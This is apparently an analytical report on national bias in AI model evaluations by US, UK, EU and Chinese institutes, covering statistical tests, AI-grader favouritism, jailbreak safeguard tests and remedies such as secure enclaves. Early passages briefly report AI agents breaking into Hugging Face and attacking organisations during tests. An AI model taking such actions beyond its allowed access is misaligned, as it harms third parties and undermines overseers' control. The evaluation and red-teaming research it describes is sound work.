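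China's state news agency, Xinhua, covered UK AISI's August report under a headline that translates as "Some US AI models found to persist in harmful behaviour during tests" (Zhang, 2026). Neither the report's title nor the headline of Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* mentions a country.

The body of the Xinhua story is more careful than Lutnick's post. Zhang explains that the testers had opened internet access and disabled some safety features, repeats that they found no real-world harm, and includes replies from Anthropic and OpenAI. But Zhang reports that two American models were responsible for every action without saying how many runs each model had. Those two models accounted for 78 of the 122 runs. The story also omits the faulty prompts.

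Lutnick and Xinhua each publicised a result that suited their own government, without having to misreport a number. Such selection can leave the public with a biased picture even when every test is fair. It offers little evidence about bias at UK AISI, which produced one of the reports and helped to produce the other.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's evaluator is also a regulator, with powers to punish developers that UK AISI lacks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include the systems behind most chatbots. It can evaluate a model itself to check whether the developer complies, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

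The first companies under scrutiny are American. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information in October and was assessing the replies.

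Its legal authority is uncertain, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk. In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disputed the Act's scope.

The Chinese news outlet Yangcheng Pai (2026) relayed state television's account under a headline that described the two firms as American. Both are American, but the Commission's choice to target them isn't good evidence of European bias against American companies, because both had announced serious incidents themselves. A fair test would compare its treatment of these firms with its treatment of a Chinese or European developer after a similar disclosure. Regulators who act on disclosures will also tend to investigate the companies that disclose most,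 wherever they are based.

### Three institutes, one model, different scores

Britain and the EU also test models through an international network of government AI institutes, founded in 2024. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

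The network's first joint exercise shows how far honest testers can differ. In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives their results on school mathematics problems and on a reading test that includes unanswerable questions:

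| Institute | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Reading (SQuAD2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |

On both tests, the American model got its highest score from the American institute. The three teams shared their code and logs and attributed this to differences in how they ran the tests, though it could look like home bias. In mathematics, they had set different limits on answer length and used different software to extract the final number. Fixing this reduced the largest gap from 6.5 points to 1.6. On the reading test, the American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent more time improving the instructions.

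The reading gap of 9.4 points is bigger than GPT-5's lead over DeepSeek V3.1 on five of the eight benchmarks that CAISI published for both. An evaluator that took that much extra care with domestic models alone could create a lead of this size or hide one. The exercise included no foreign model, so it can't show whether the American team would have done so. A gap of this size also can't explain GPT-5's leads of about 30 points on the two cyber benchmarks.

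### Later exercises, and China's absence

The second exercise, in early 2025, tested how well models followed safety rules in different languages. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists nine participants, which were led by Singapore, Japan and Britain and did not include the United States.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, in which the same nine tested AI agents. Singapore ran one half, which checked in nine languages whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information. Two AI models graded the agents' behaviour, and people who knew each language graded it separately. The AI graders disagreed with the people on 15 to 41 percent of tasks, depending on the grader and the language.

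The AI graders were usually more lenient than the human graders, but both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. An evaluator who used their grades to compare a model's behaviour in English and Mandarin could mistake this strictness for a fault in the model. The human graders also sometimes disagreed with each other, for example over whether an agent should send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

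Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the other half, on hacking. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) presents the office's role as a use of its technical expertise. The three gave two open models the same tasks while varying the instructions, the tools, the token limit and the randomness of the answers. Most of these changes made little difference, although more randomness hurt one model's performance. The choice of benchmark mattered most. Seah and colleagues tested only two models, but their result suggests that a biased evaluator could skew the results more by choosing a favorable benchmark than by adjusting the settings.

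The joint exercises cannot show whether the members favour particular countries' models. The first used a single American model, and the third used models identified only by letters. The members wanted to improve their methods rather than rank companies, and anonymity probably made cooperation easier.

In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance on good practice, which covers how to make evaluations comparable. In a related paper, Canada's institute argued for as much transparency as possible, except for details such as dangerous test questions and jailbreaks. UK AISI and CAISI left the names of comparison models out of the Kimi K3 assessment, also in July, though those names don't obviously belong among the details to withhold.

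China isn't a member of the network, even though the third exercise covered its main language. CAISI's stated aims in connection with the network include reflecting "American values" and countering "authoritarian influence", so an invitation to China seems very unlikely. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping promised cooperation with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which observers see as a rival to American-led efforts. If both groups test models, agreement among the members of either one will be weak evidence that its results are neutral.

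### Allies, customers and competitors

Britain's alliance with the United States is a reason for caution, although geopolitical ties did little to explain credit ratings. UK AISI's dependence on American companies may matter more. Anthropic and OpenAI let the institute test their models with filters switched off, and it would lose much of its value if they stopped. The August report embarrassed both companies, which is good evidence that this dependence hasn't silenced the institute. But the report also embarrassed UK AISI, which had to explain its own lapse in supervision and had already told GitHub about the activity, much of which took place on its site.

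Britain also buys AI models, and Chatham House describes Washington and Beijing as arguing over whose it should use. A buyer gains from accurate tests, because overrating American models could lead it to pay far more for the same work. On the tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI spent $12.50 per task with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4. But a government that already depends on one supplier may not welcome evidence that it chose badly.

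The EU buys foreign models but also has developers of its own, such as Mistral in France. If its testers were equally hard on all foreign models, their comparisons between American and Chinese models would still be fair, although their comparisons of those models with Mistral's would not. A competitor can therefore be a better judge of two foreign countries' models than an ally of one of those countries.

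The earlier skating marks show how an ally can mislead. The Canadian judge put the Canadian skater 1.0 points ahead, and the Italian judge put her 0.4 ahead. Suppose a third judge puts her 0.8 ahead. If that judge is neutral, the Canadian judge favoured the Canadian skater by 0.2 and the Italian judge favoured the Italian skater by 0.4, so the Italian judge looks more biased. But if the third judge leans towards Canada by 0.2, the true lead is 0.6, and the Canadian judge's bias is 0.4 while the Italian judge's is 0.2.

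British results that match CAISI's therefore can't rule out a bias that both institutes share. But they make a purely American error less likely, especially for GLM-5.2, because the two institutes reached the same answer with different tests.

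## How to test for national bias across evaluators

Researchers can measure national bias in figure skating because judges from many countries mark the same performances. The same method would work for AI if American and Chinese institutes tested the same models on the same tasks. CAISI and Beijing-AISI haven't done this in their safety tests, so nobody can yet use the method to check those tests for national bias.

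### The regression

The basic model is:

score = model effect + task effect + evaluator effect + β × home + error

Each score is one evaluator's result for one model on one task. "Home" is 1 when the evaluator and the model's developer come from the same country, and 0 otherwise. The other terms are:

- The model effect is how good the model is, judging by everyone who tested it.
- The task effect is how easy the task is for models in general.
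- The evaluator effect is how generous the evaluator is to all models. A small token budget, for example, lowers every score.
- β is the number of points that evaluators add for models from their own country.
- The error is everything else, including luck.

If CAISI is the only evaluator, "home" is 1 for every American model and 0 for every Chinese one. Adding 5 points to every American model's quality and subtracting 5 from β then fits the scores exactly as well, so the regression can't separate quality from bias. Adding a Chinese institute helps, unlike adding a second American one, because an American model is a home model for CAISI and a foreign one for the Chinese testers. The two institutes must test the same models, or each model's quality would again be estimated from only one country's scores. They must also use the same tasks, or β would include any advantage that one institute's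 tasks give one country's models.

Researchers also have to decide beforehand whether a high or a low score counts as favourable, which isn't obvious for tests of hacking ability.

Percentages near the top of the scale can also produce a false β. Suppose a lenient evaluator scores two models at 98 and 90 percent, and a stricter one uses settings that cut every model's odds of success to a quarter. The better model's odds fall from 49 to 12.25, a score of 92 percent, and the weaker model's fall from 9 to 2.25, a score of 69 percent. The gap grows from 8 points to 23, although the stricter evaluator treated both models alike. If the two evaluators came from different countries, this would look like 15 points of national bias. Running the regression on the logarithm of the odds avoids the problem. CAISI's item response model already uses that scale, so researchers would only have to add the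 evaluator effect and β to it.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, used the same design to study AI models that judge other models' answers. They used one judge from each of four model families: Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen, and Yi from the Chinese company 01.AI. Each judge compared answers from every pair of families, for a total of 9,312 judgements. No model judged its own answers, but judges saw answers from other models in their family.

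The obvious way to look for favouritism is to compare how often a judge prefers its own family with how often it prefers the others. By that measure, Qwen favoured its family by 16 points and Yi didn't favour its family at all. But Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's the worst, and the measure mostly tracked quality. Awuni and colleagues instead compared different judges' support for the same family:

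| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

Yi's judge turns out to be as biased as Qwen's. Its bias was invisible before because the answers it favoured were weak.

### An invented example

These scores for two models are invented:

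| | American model | Chinese model | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| American evaluator | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Chinese evaluator | 74 | 72 | 2 |

The two leads differ by 8 points, which is the sum of the two home biases. The regression has a single β for both countries, so it would split the 8 equally and estimate β as 4 and the true lead as 6. As with the skating judges, we can't tell from the scores how much of the 8 points came from each evaluator. If neither is biased against its own side, the true lead could be anywhere from 2 to 10.

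Now suppose a neutral third evaluator finds a lead of 7. The American evaluator's bias is then 10 − 7 = 3 points and the Chinese evaluator's is 7 − 2 = 5. But this depends on the third evaluator being neutral:

| Third evaluator's bias | True lead | American evaluator's bias | Chinese evaluator's bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 points towards the American model | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 points towards the American model | 3 | 7 | 1 |
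| 2 points towards the Chinese model | 9 | 1 | 7 |

The total is 8 in every row, so a biased third evaluator can't create or hide national bias overall. It can only change how much of that bias is attributed to the American evaluator and how much to the Chinese one. If the third evaluator favours the American model by more than one point, the American evaluator is the more biased of the two, but anyone who assumes the third evaluator is neutral will conclude the opposite. A fourth evaluator from another country would provide a check, because if two supposedly neutral evaluators find clearly different leads, at least one of them is unreliable.

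### How many tasks it takes

Some of the 8 points could be luck. If a model solves a share p of n tasks, the variance of its score is p(1 − p)/n. The 8 points come from four scores, so with independent runs their standard error is:

√(4 × p(1 − p)/n)

At an accuracy of about 70 percent, this gives:

| Tasks | Standard error, in points | 95 percent interval around 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5.3 | −2.4 to 18.4 |
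| 1,000 | 2.9 | 2.3 to 13.7 |
| 2,000 | 2.0 | 4.0 to 12.0 |

With 300 tasks, a result of 8 points is compatible with no bias. Researchers would need about 1,030 tasks for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true total of 8 points at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. They would need four times as many to detect a true total of 4 points. For comparison, the six benchmarks whose sizes CAISI gives in its GLM-5.2 report together contain 958 tasks, 489 of them from SWE-bench Verified.

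Using the same tasks in all four runs reduces the number of tasks needed. The figures above assume that each run used a fresh set. When the runs share tasks, very easy and very hard tasks affect every score equally and cancel out of the comparison. If the results on each task have a correlation of ρ between any two runs, the variance of the comparison is multiplied by 1 − ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error for 300 tasks falls from 5.3 points to 3.7, and about 515 tasks give the precision that would otherwise require 1,030. Evaluators would have to publish results for each task for anyone to take advantage of this.

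### Why a shortage of evaluators is harder to fix

Adding more tasks can't remove differences between evaluators that have nothing to do with nationality. For example, one institute's software might cut off a particular model's long answers. Suppose that quirks like this raise or lower each evaluator's score for each model by about 3 points. The 8-point result combines four such scores, so its standard error is at least √4 × 3 = 6 points, however many tasks are used. Three points is plausible, because the American, British and Singaporean institutes' scores differed by up to 9.4 points when they gave Llama 3.1 the same reading test. Some of that difference was probably due to some institutes grading every model more strictly, which would cancel out in the 8-point result.

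Testing several models from each country helps average out quirks that affect single models, but it doesn't help if an institute's setup happens to suit all American models better than all Chinese ones. Finding out whether such a pattern depends on the evaluator's nationality requires more evaluators.

Suppose two American and two Chinese institutes test the same models, and the two American institutes find the two largest leads for American models. This would happen by chance one time in six, because there are six ways to choose two institutes out of four. With three institutes from each country, the chance of the equivalent result is one in 20, and with four from each it is one in 70. Very few government institutes have published named scores for both American and Chinese models, so it will be a long time before this test can give a convincing result.

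The study of AI judges had the same weakness, since the size of the effect depended heavily on one of the four judges. When Awuni and colleagues removed Qwen's judge, average favouritism fell from 6.7 points to 3.7. Removing any other judge raised it to between 7.1 and 9.1. The effect stayed positive whichever judge they removed.

### Tasks that suit one country's models

A task shows differential item functioning if it is easier for one group than for another group of equal overall ability. CAISI's model gives each task a single difficulty, δ, which applies to every AI model. To test that assumption, researchers can add a term:

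p = σ(θ − δ − d × C)

Here θ is the model's ability and C is 1 for a Chinese model and 0 for an American one. If d is 0, the task is equally hard for Chinese and American models of the same ability. If d is 1, a Chinese model that would have a 50 percent chance of solving the task if d were 0 has only a 27 percent chance.

Large differences of this kind are common between languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared translated benchmark questions with the English originals. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, 48 percent of the questions tested were significantly easier or harder than their English versions, after allowing for overall differences. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the figure was 32 percent, and in Swahili it reached 69 percent. Across both benchmarks, the average shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage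 points. An American institute that tests in English and a Chinese institute that tests in Chinese may therefore be setting different tasks, even if one test is a faithful translation of the other.

Far less work compares groups of models. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, calls the search for differential item functioning across model families "still nascent". The search is worthwhile because, as *Position* (2025) argues, developers fine-tune their models to different degrees and on different data, so a benchmark may not measure the same thing in each.

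When testing a single question for bias, the sample size is the number of models, which is small. CAISI used 35 models to estimate V4's ability. If 20 were American and 15 Chinese, and about half of each group solved a task, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of 17 percentage points, so only a gap of about 34 points would be statistically significant. Testing all 285 puzzles in CTF-Archive-Diamond at the usual 5% threshold would also flag about 14 by chance. Testing whole benchmarks or types of task would be more practical than testing single questions.

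The method also cannot detect bias that makes every task harder for Chinese models by the same amount, because the models would appear less able overall and no task would stand out. A flagged task is not necessarily unfair, either. Chinese models may do unusually well on mathematics because their developers put more effort into it, which is a real strength. Reviewers can use the test to choose which tasks to inspect for a cause, whether innocent or suspicious, such as instructions that only some models can follow.

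### Changing the benchmarks and weights

An evaluator can favour its own country through its choice of benchmarks even if every score is accurate. One check is to recalculate the result for every reasonable set of benchmarks and weights. If most versions gave American models a small lead and an American evaluator had published one of the largest leads, its choice would look suspicious.

CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 gives scores on nine benchmarks, which can form 511 different sets. By the plain average of CAISI's rounded scores, Opus 4.6 beats V4 in 465 of the sets, ties in four and loses in 42. All 42 leave out the three hard tests, CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. These counts aren't probabilities, since many of the sets would be poor choices. But any set that covers all five of CAISI's fields must include a hacking test and a test of abstract reasoning, and Opus 4.6 beats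 V4 in every such set.

The size of the lead is less stable:

| Weighting | Opus 4.6's lead over V4, in points |
|---|---|
| All nine benchmarks equally | 4.8 |
| All five fields equally, as CAISI does | 7.7 |
| Fields equally, without abstract reasoning | 5.3 |
| Fields equally, without cyber | 6.1 |
| Fields equally, without software | 7.0 |
| Fields equally, without science | 9.7 |
| Fields equally, without mathematics | 10.3 |

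CAISI's weights give Opus 4.6 a bigger lead than weighting each benchmark equally would, because V4 does well in mathematics, which accounts for three of the nine benchmarks but only one of the five fields. CAISI's choice is defensible, since three similar contests don't provide three times as much information, and its result is in the middle of the range. CAISI calculates its eight-month lag using item response theory, not averages, so this exercise tests the direction of the result better than its size.

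The same exercise with GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 gives a clearer result. Opus 4.8 leads in 499 of the 511 sets, and the other 12 contain only GPQA and mathematics contests.

Awuni and colleagues recalculated their result in 72 ways, changing how they handled ties, which questions they used and how large the judges were. Favouritism ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points, with a median of 10.5. Their headline figure of 6.7 is in the lowest quarter, so they probably didn't pick their method to exaggerate the effect.

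Reweighting can only use benchmarks that somebody has run. If CAISI never tested a skill at which Chinese models excel, no set of weights would reveal that strength. Including benchmarks that Chinese institutes chose would make the check much stronger.

### Whether AI graders take sides

AI models now grade many of the answers in these evaluations. The American model GPT-4o graded most of the answers for Beijing-AISI, and CAISI used AI graders for its safeguard tests and for FrontierScience. A biased grader could favour models from its own developer or country. This bias isn't a concern for tasks such as SWE-bench Verified, where a program checks whether the code works.

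There is good evidence that some AI judges favour their developer's models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to other models in their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges didn't. The effects were small, though comparable to the differences between leading models. *UDA* (2025) found that, on one benchmark, judges rated their own answers anywhere from 38 percent lower to 90 percent higher than other judges did.

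A judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better. To separate quality from bias, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared each judge's scores with "gold" judgements that stand in for the answers' real quality. Awuni and colleagues had two researchers compare answers without knowing where they came from, and the two agreed on a verdict for 266 of 400 pairs. Accounting for those verdicts barely changed the family effect, so quality probably doesn't explain it.

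Familiarity explains more of the favouritism judges show towards their own model family. Each word or word fragment in an answer from the judge's own family was about twice as predictable to the judge as one from another family. Accounting for predictability reduced the family effect by 61 percent, much as accounting for language shrank the home effect in credit ratings. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the favouritism, since good answers might be more predictable to judges.

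Evidence of national favouritism is much thinner. Awuni and colleagues had two American and two Chinese families, but they tested for loyalty to a family and not to a country. Two studies that compared American and Chinese graders directly found little difference:

- *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) had GPT-4o-mini and a Chinese model grade 1,505 answers about tensions between the United States and China. They gave the same label 97.9 percent of the time, and agreement was still high after allowing for chance.
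- *Poli-Bias* (2026) used Claude and Zhipu's GLM-4.7 to look for favouritism in answers about international conflicts. Both graders ranked the models consistently, and hiding the names of the countries made little difference to the scores.

Two graders can agree and still share a bias, perhaps because they were trained on similar text. But the results make it less likely that switching from an American grader to a Chinese one would overturn a ranking.

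Telling a grader who wrote an answer can change its ratings more than switching graders does. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate how much they agreed with 4,800 statements on social and political topics. Without source information, average agreement was above 90 percent for every combination of grader and writer. When the researchers attributed the statements to "a person from China", agreement fell for all four graders, and it fell most for the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, by 6 points overall and by 24 on international politics.

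DeepSeek gave one statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85 percent when the author was described as "a person" and zero when the author was "a person from China". Its explanations suggest that the score fell because it expected a Chinese person to follow Beijing's position, not because of simple hostility to Chinese people. But hiding the source doesn't remove political preferences. When DeepSeek didn't know who had written statements on Taiwan's sovereignty, it agreed 92 percent with its own and only 56 percent with those by the American model Grok 2.

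General leniency can also look like national bias. In *Jury Duty* (2026), models' ratings of images of Chinese culture were much closer to Chinese people's ratings than to Americans', with average errors of 0.94 and 1.83. But the models hardly ever gave the two lowest marks to anything, and the Chinese raters were more generous than the American ones, so a grader that was lenient toward everything would agree more with the Chinese raters for that reason alone.

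The order of the answers may also influence graders that compare two of them. In Awuni and colleagues' study, judges changed their verdict 55 percent of the time when the same two answers swapped places. If order had no effect and a judge picked one answer with probability p each time, the chance of a reversal would be 2p(1 − p), which can't exceed 50 percent. A higher rate means that order is affecting the result. Gemma reversed 79 percent of its verdicts, so a test that used it and always showed the American answer first would have a large American bias even if nationality had no effect on its verdicts.

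For Beijing-AISI, the main risk is that GPT-4o was lenient towards GPT models. Such leniency can't explain why the Claude models came first. Beijing-AISI could check for other effects by having a Chinese model and human graders regrade a sample of the answers with the model names hidden.

### CAISI and Beijing-AISI side by side

The two institutes' safety tests have no model in common. The closest available comparison uses different models from the same developers:

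| | CAISI | Beijing-AISI, unsafe answers to content prompts with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-0528 complied with 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak | V3.2: 9.6%; V3.2-Speciale: 45.3% |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests, even with the best of 30 jailbreaks | GLM-4.7: 2.4% |
| Moonshot | No jailbreak results in its report on K2 Thinking | K2: 18.0%; K2.5: 0.7% |
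| American models | 8% on average, in the same test as R1-0528 | 9.4% on average for eight models |

It would be careless to estimate the two institutes' combined bias by applying a difference-in-differences to these figures. In the test that NIST announced, DeepSeek's model did 86 points worse than the American ones. In the results from Tong and colleagues, V3.2 did only 0.2 points worse than the American average. The calculation would therefore put the combined bias at about 86 points.

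That number is meaningless because it depends so heavily on which models are compared. Replacing V3.2 with Speciale, which shares its basic design, reduces it to 50. Comparing Speciale with Claude Haiku 4.5 reduces it to 41, while comparing V3.2 with Gemini 2.5 Flash raises it to 109. Even a neighbouring version can be a poor substitute for the model that the other institute tested, since Moonshot's rate fell from 18.0 percent to 0.7 percent between K2 and K2.5.

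The attacks also differ. In the cyber part of its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI chose the most effective of 30 jailbreaks for each model. Beijing-AISI's content scores appear to be averages over five fixed jailbreaks. If one of the five always works on a model and the other four never do, the average success rate is 20 percent, but the best jailbreak's is 100 percent. Two unbiased institutes could each report a different one of these numbers for the same model.

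CAISI and Beijing-AISI also used different prompts. CAISI's cyber safeguard test has 30 requests, all openly malicious, while Beijing-AISI's content prompts include hate speech, privacy and misinformation. CAISI also measured how much useful detail an answer contained, and found that the best jailbreak tended to reduce the detail in GLM-5.2's answers, which a count of unsafe answers alone would not show.

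How each institute ran the models could also affect the results. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers and warns that testing them through the developers' services might give different results, especially on safeguards. If Beijing-AISI used those services, it may have tested some models together with their developers' filters.

The rankings are more informative than the percentages. Both institutes found DeepSeek's models easier to jailbreak than the best American ones, and Beijing-AISI had no national reason to invent that result. They also broadly agree on how Zhipu's GLM models rank. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models it tested but more often than the American ones. In Beijing-AISI's test of help with weapons of mass destruction, GLM-4.7 gave unsafe answers 80 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for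 DeepSeek V3.2, 59 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 47 percent for GPT-5.2. The agreement isn't perfect, because Kimi K2.5, another Chinese model, gave unsafe answers 55 percent of the time in that test, less often than both GLM-4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

This makes it unlikely that American bias alone explains DeepSeek's poor safety results. It doesn't show whether CAISI exaggerated the gap, Beijing-AISI understated it, or both measured it fairly under different conditions. It also doesn't test CAISI's findings on censorship, because Beijing-AISI published nothing comparable.

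CAISI could supply much of the missing data without help from Beijing, because Beijing-AISI has published its questions and jailbreaks, and anyone can download DeepSeek V3.2 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. In Beijing-AISI's test, DeepSeek V3.2 gave unsafe answers to 9.6 percent of the content prompts with jailbreaks, and Llama 4 Maverick to 30.5 percent. Suppose CAISI ran the same 300 prompts on both models and found similar rates. The gap between the models' rates could then be compared across the two institutes, and the difference would have a standard error of no more than about 4.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a combined bias of about 13 points. But with only one institute from each country, it would still be impossible to tell national bias from the habits of the two teams.

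## Mixed panels, blind protocols and other remedies for AI evaluation

Statistics can reveal national bias only after institutes have produced comparable scores. Evaluators can also change how they test, so that a preference for their own country's models is less able to affect the scores. Most of the methods below come from sport, medicine or laboratory science. Few government testers of AI have tried them, so there is little direct evidence of how well they would work.

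| Remedy | Where it limits bias | Needs the rival country's help? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed panel | Every stage | Yes |
| Exchange of secret tests | Choice of benchmarks | Yes |
| Blind grading and analysis | Grading, reporting | No |
| Commitment in advance | Choice of benchmarks and comparison models | No |
| Right of reply | Elicitation, grading | Only the developer's |
| Release of transcripts and old questions | Elicitation, grading | No |
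| Comparison between laboratories | Elicitation, grading | Yes |
| Statistical correction | Every stage, in principle | Yes, for comparable scores |

### Mixed panels

A mixed panel has evaluators from several countries, including those whose models it compares. Evaluators from each country can object to the others' choices before those choices affect a score.

A mixed panel's credibility depends partly on who appoints its members. CAISI's mandate includes representing American interests abroad and guarding against foreign regulation of American technology, so a panel it appointed alone would have little credibility in Beijing. The China AI Safety and Development Association is China's counterpart in talks with foreign institutes, but in June 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that it didn't appear set up to test models. Beijing-AISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory do test models, but they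 don't have that diplomatic role.

No international body is an obvious host either. China isn't in the network of government AI institutes. The Chinese-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization has 29 founding signatories, none of them a major Western democracy, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026).

The two sides could instead set up a panel for a single comparison. Each would nominate ten people and strike up to five of the other's nominees, and the organisers would draw members from those left. This would remove the most partisan candidates, which figure skating can't do while national federations choose its judges. The panel would also need members from other countries. Remler complains that some countries in the existing network hedge between Washington and Beijing, but those may be the only countries that both governments would accept.

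The average and the median both have weaknesses as ways to combine the scores. Suppose the American, Chinese and neutral evaluators find American leads of 10, 2 and 7 points. The average is 6.3 and the median is 7. If the American evaluator had reported an exaggerated lead of 20, the average would rise to 9.7 and the median would stay at 7. But the median is the neutral evaluator's figure whenever that falls between the other two, so whoever picks the neutral evaluator largely determines the result. It's safer to publish all three evaluators' figures.

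For tests of useful skills, each side should set up its own model, because it has the knowledge and the motive to get the best performance. Z.ai's own prompt, for example, raised GLM-5.2's mathematics scores in CAISI's tests. In tests of dangerous skills, each side would like its own model to fail, so both sides could set up both models, and the panel could count the higher score for each. Neither side could then lower its own model's score by making a weak attempt, provided the rival made a serious one. Taking the higher of two scores can raise the result slightly by chance, but this applies to both models.

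The objection is that neither government would show a rival its most sensitive tests. According to the Asia Society report, Chinese officials would be more open to joint work against cyber, biological and chemical misuse than to proposals about losing control of AI. But the test questions in those three fields are among the most dangerous to share.

### Sharing secret tests

To keep one country from choosing all the benchmarks, each country could write a secret test, and both models could take both tests. If the American model leads by 12 points on the American test and 4 on the Chinese one, readers can see how much the choice of test matters.

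At present such an exchange would be lopsided. CAISI can download DeepSeek's weights and run secret questions on its own computers, so DeepSeek never sees them. A Chinese institute that tests a closed American model has to send its questions to the developer's servers. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) points out that this exposes the questions in plain text, and that even a contract may not stop them from accidentally leaking into later training.

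They tested a technical solution, a secure enclave. This is a computer whose chip encrypts everything in its memory, so that not even the company hosting it can read the contents. The procedure has six main steps:

1. One party rents the enclave and starts it with software that both have agreed on.
2. The chip signs a fingerprint of that software, and each party checks it.
3. Each party uploads its secrets in encrypted form, the developer its model and the evaluator its questions.
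4. Each party reviews the other's code. It may hide parts of its own code if those parts use only approved functions that can't send data out.
5. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and releases only the agreed results.
6. The enclave shuts down.

Google DeepMind announced a trial of double-blind evaluation in August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The non-profit AVERI and Singapore's AI institute each tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither tester saw the model's weights and that Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses. "Double-blind" here refers to the weights and the questions, not to whether graders knew which model they were grading.

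Encryption adds less than 5 percent to the computing cost. People's time costs more. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an earlier trial with Anthropic and the British institute in which the parties took 28 minutes to agree on and run a test of five questions on GPT-2, an old public model. Computation took only 71 seconds of that. A real evaluation would also require legal agreements and the review of much more code.

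Trust is a bigger obstacle between rivals. The enclave protects both sides unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude. In the Gemini trial, Google owned the model, supplied the cloud and ran the service that verified the enclave, while Intel and Nvidia made the chips. AVERI also had to accept some Google code that it couldn't inspect. A Chinese institute would have good reason to refuse those terms. Moving the enclave to a third country's cloud would help, but the chips would still be American.

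In March, CAISI signed an agreement with OpenMined to research evaluations in which models or benchmarks must stay confidential (CAISI, 2026). OpenMined makes the software used in both trials, so the agreement gives the American side some experience with the method, though the announcement doesn't mention Chinese partners.

### Hiding which model wrote an answer

Blinding guards against bias in grading, mainly of free-text answers. A blind protocol could work like this:

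1. An operator runs the models and saves each answer under a random code.
2. A colleague removes model names, company names and unusual formatting.
3. Graders score the answers in random order against written criteria.
4. An analyst writes and publishes the calculation without knowing which code belongs to which model.
5. The operator reveals the codes, and the analyst runs the calculation once.

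All this takes little more than a few extra hours and a strict division of labour, but models have recognisable styles that can reveal their identity. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) describes earlier research in which a trained classifier told five chat systems apart 97.1 percent of the time, when guessing would give 20 percent. Its accuracy was still 88.9 percent after the researchers shuffled the words. Formatting alone gave 73.1 percent, so removing it helps but leaves many other clues.

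AI graders may not even need special training to identify which company's model wrote an anonymized text. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., 2026) tested whether models could do this from a single story or article. Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98 percent of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For eight other companies, including Chinese ones, the best result was 35 percent. Opus 5.5 usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude.

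Blinding may therefore fail for the American model and work for the Chinese one. A grader that favoured Claude might also favour Kimi K3 by mistake, which would hide the bias when comparing those two but not when comparing Claude with DeepSeek. However, a grader that can name the author when asked does not necessarily take authorship into account while marking.

Evaluators can measure national bias in marking by adding false labels. They would randomly label half of a sample of answers "American model" and the other half "Chinese model", then compare the marks. Because the labels are random, any consistent difference comes from the labels rather than the quality of the answers. With 400 answers, about half of which pass, the difference in pass rates has a standard error of 5 points, so the test would probably detect only an effect of about 14 points or more. With 10,000 answers, which an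 AI grader can mark quickly, it would probably detect an effect of about 3 points.

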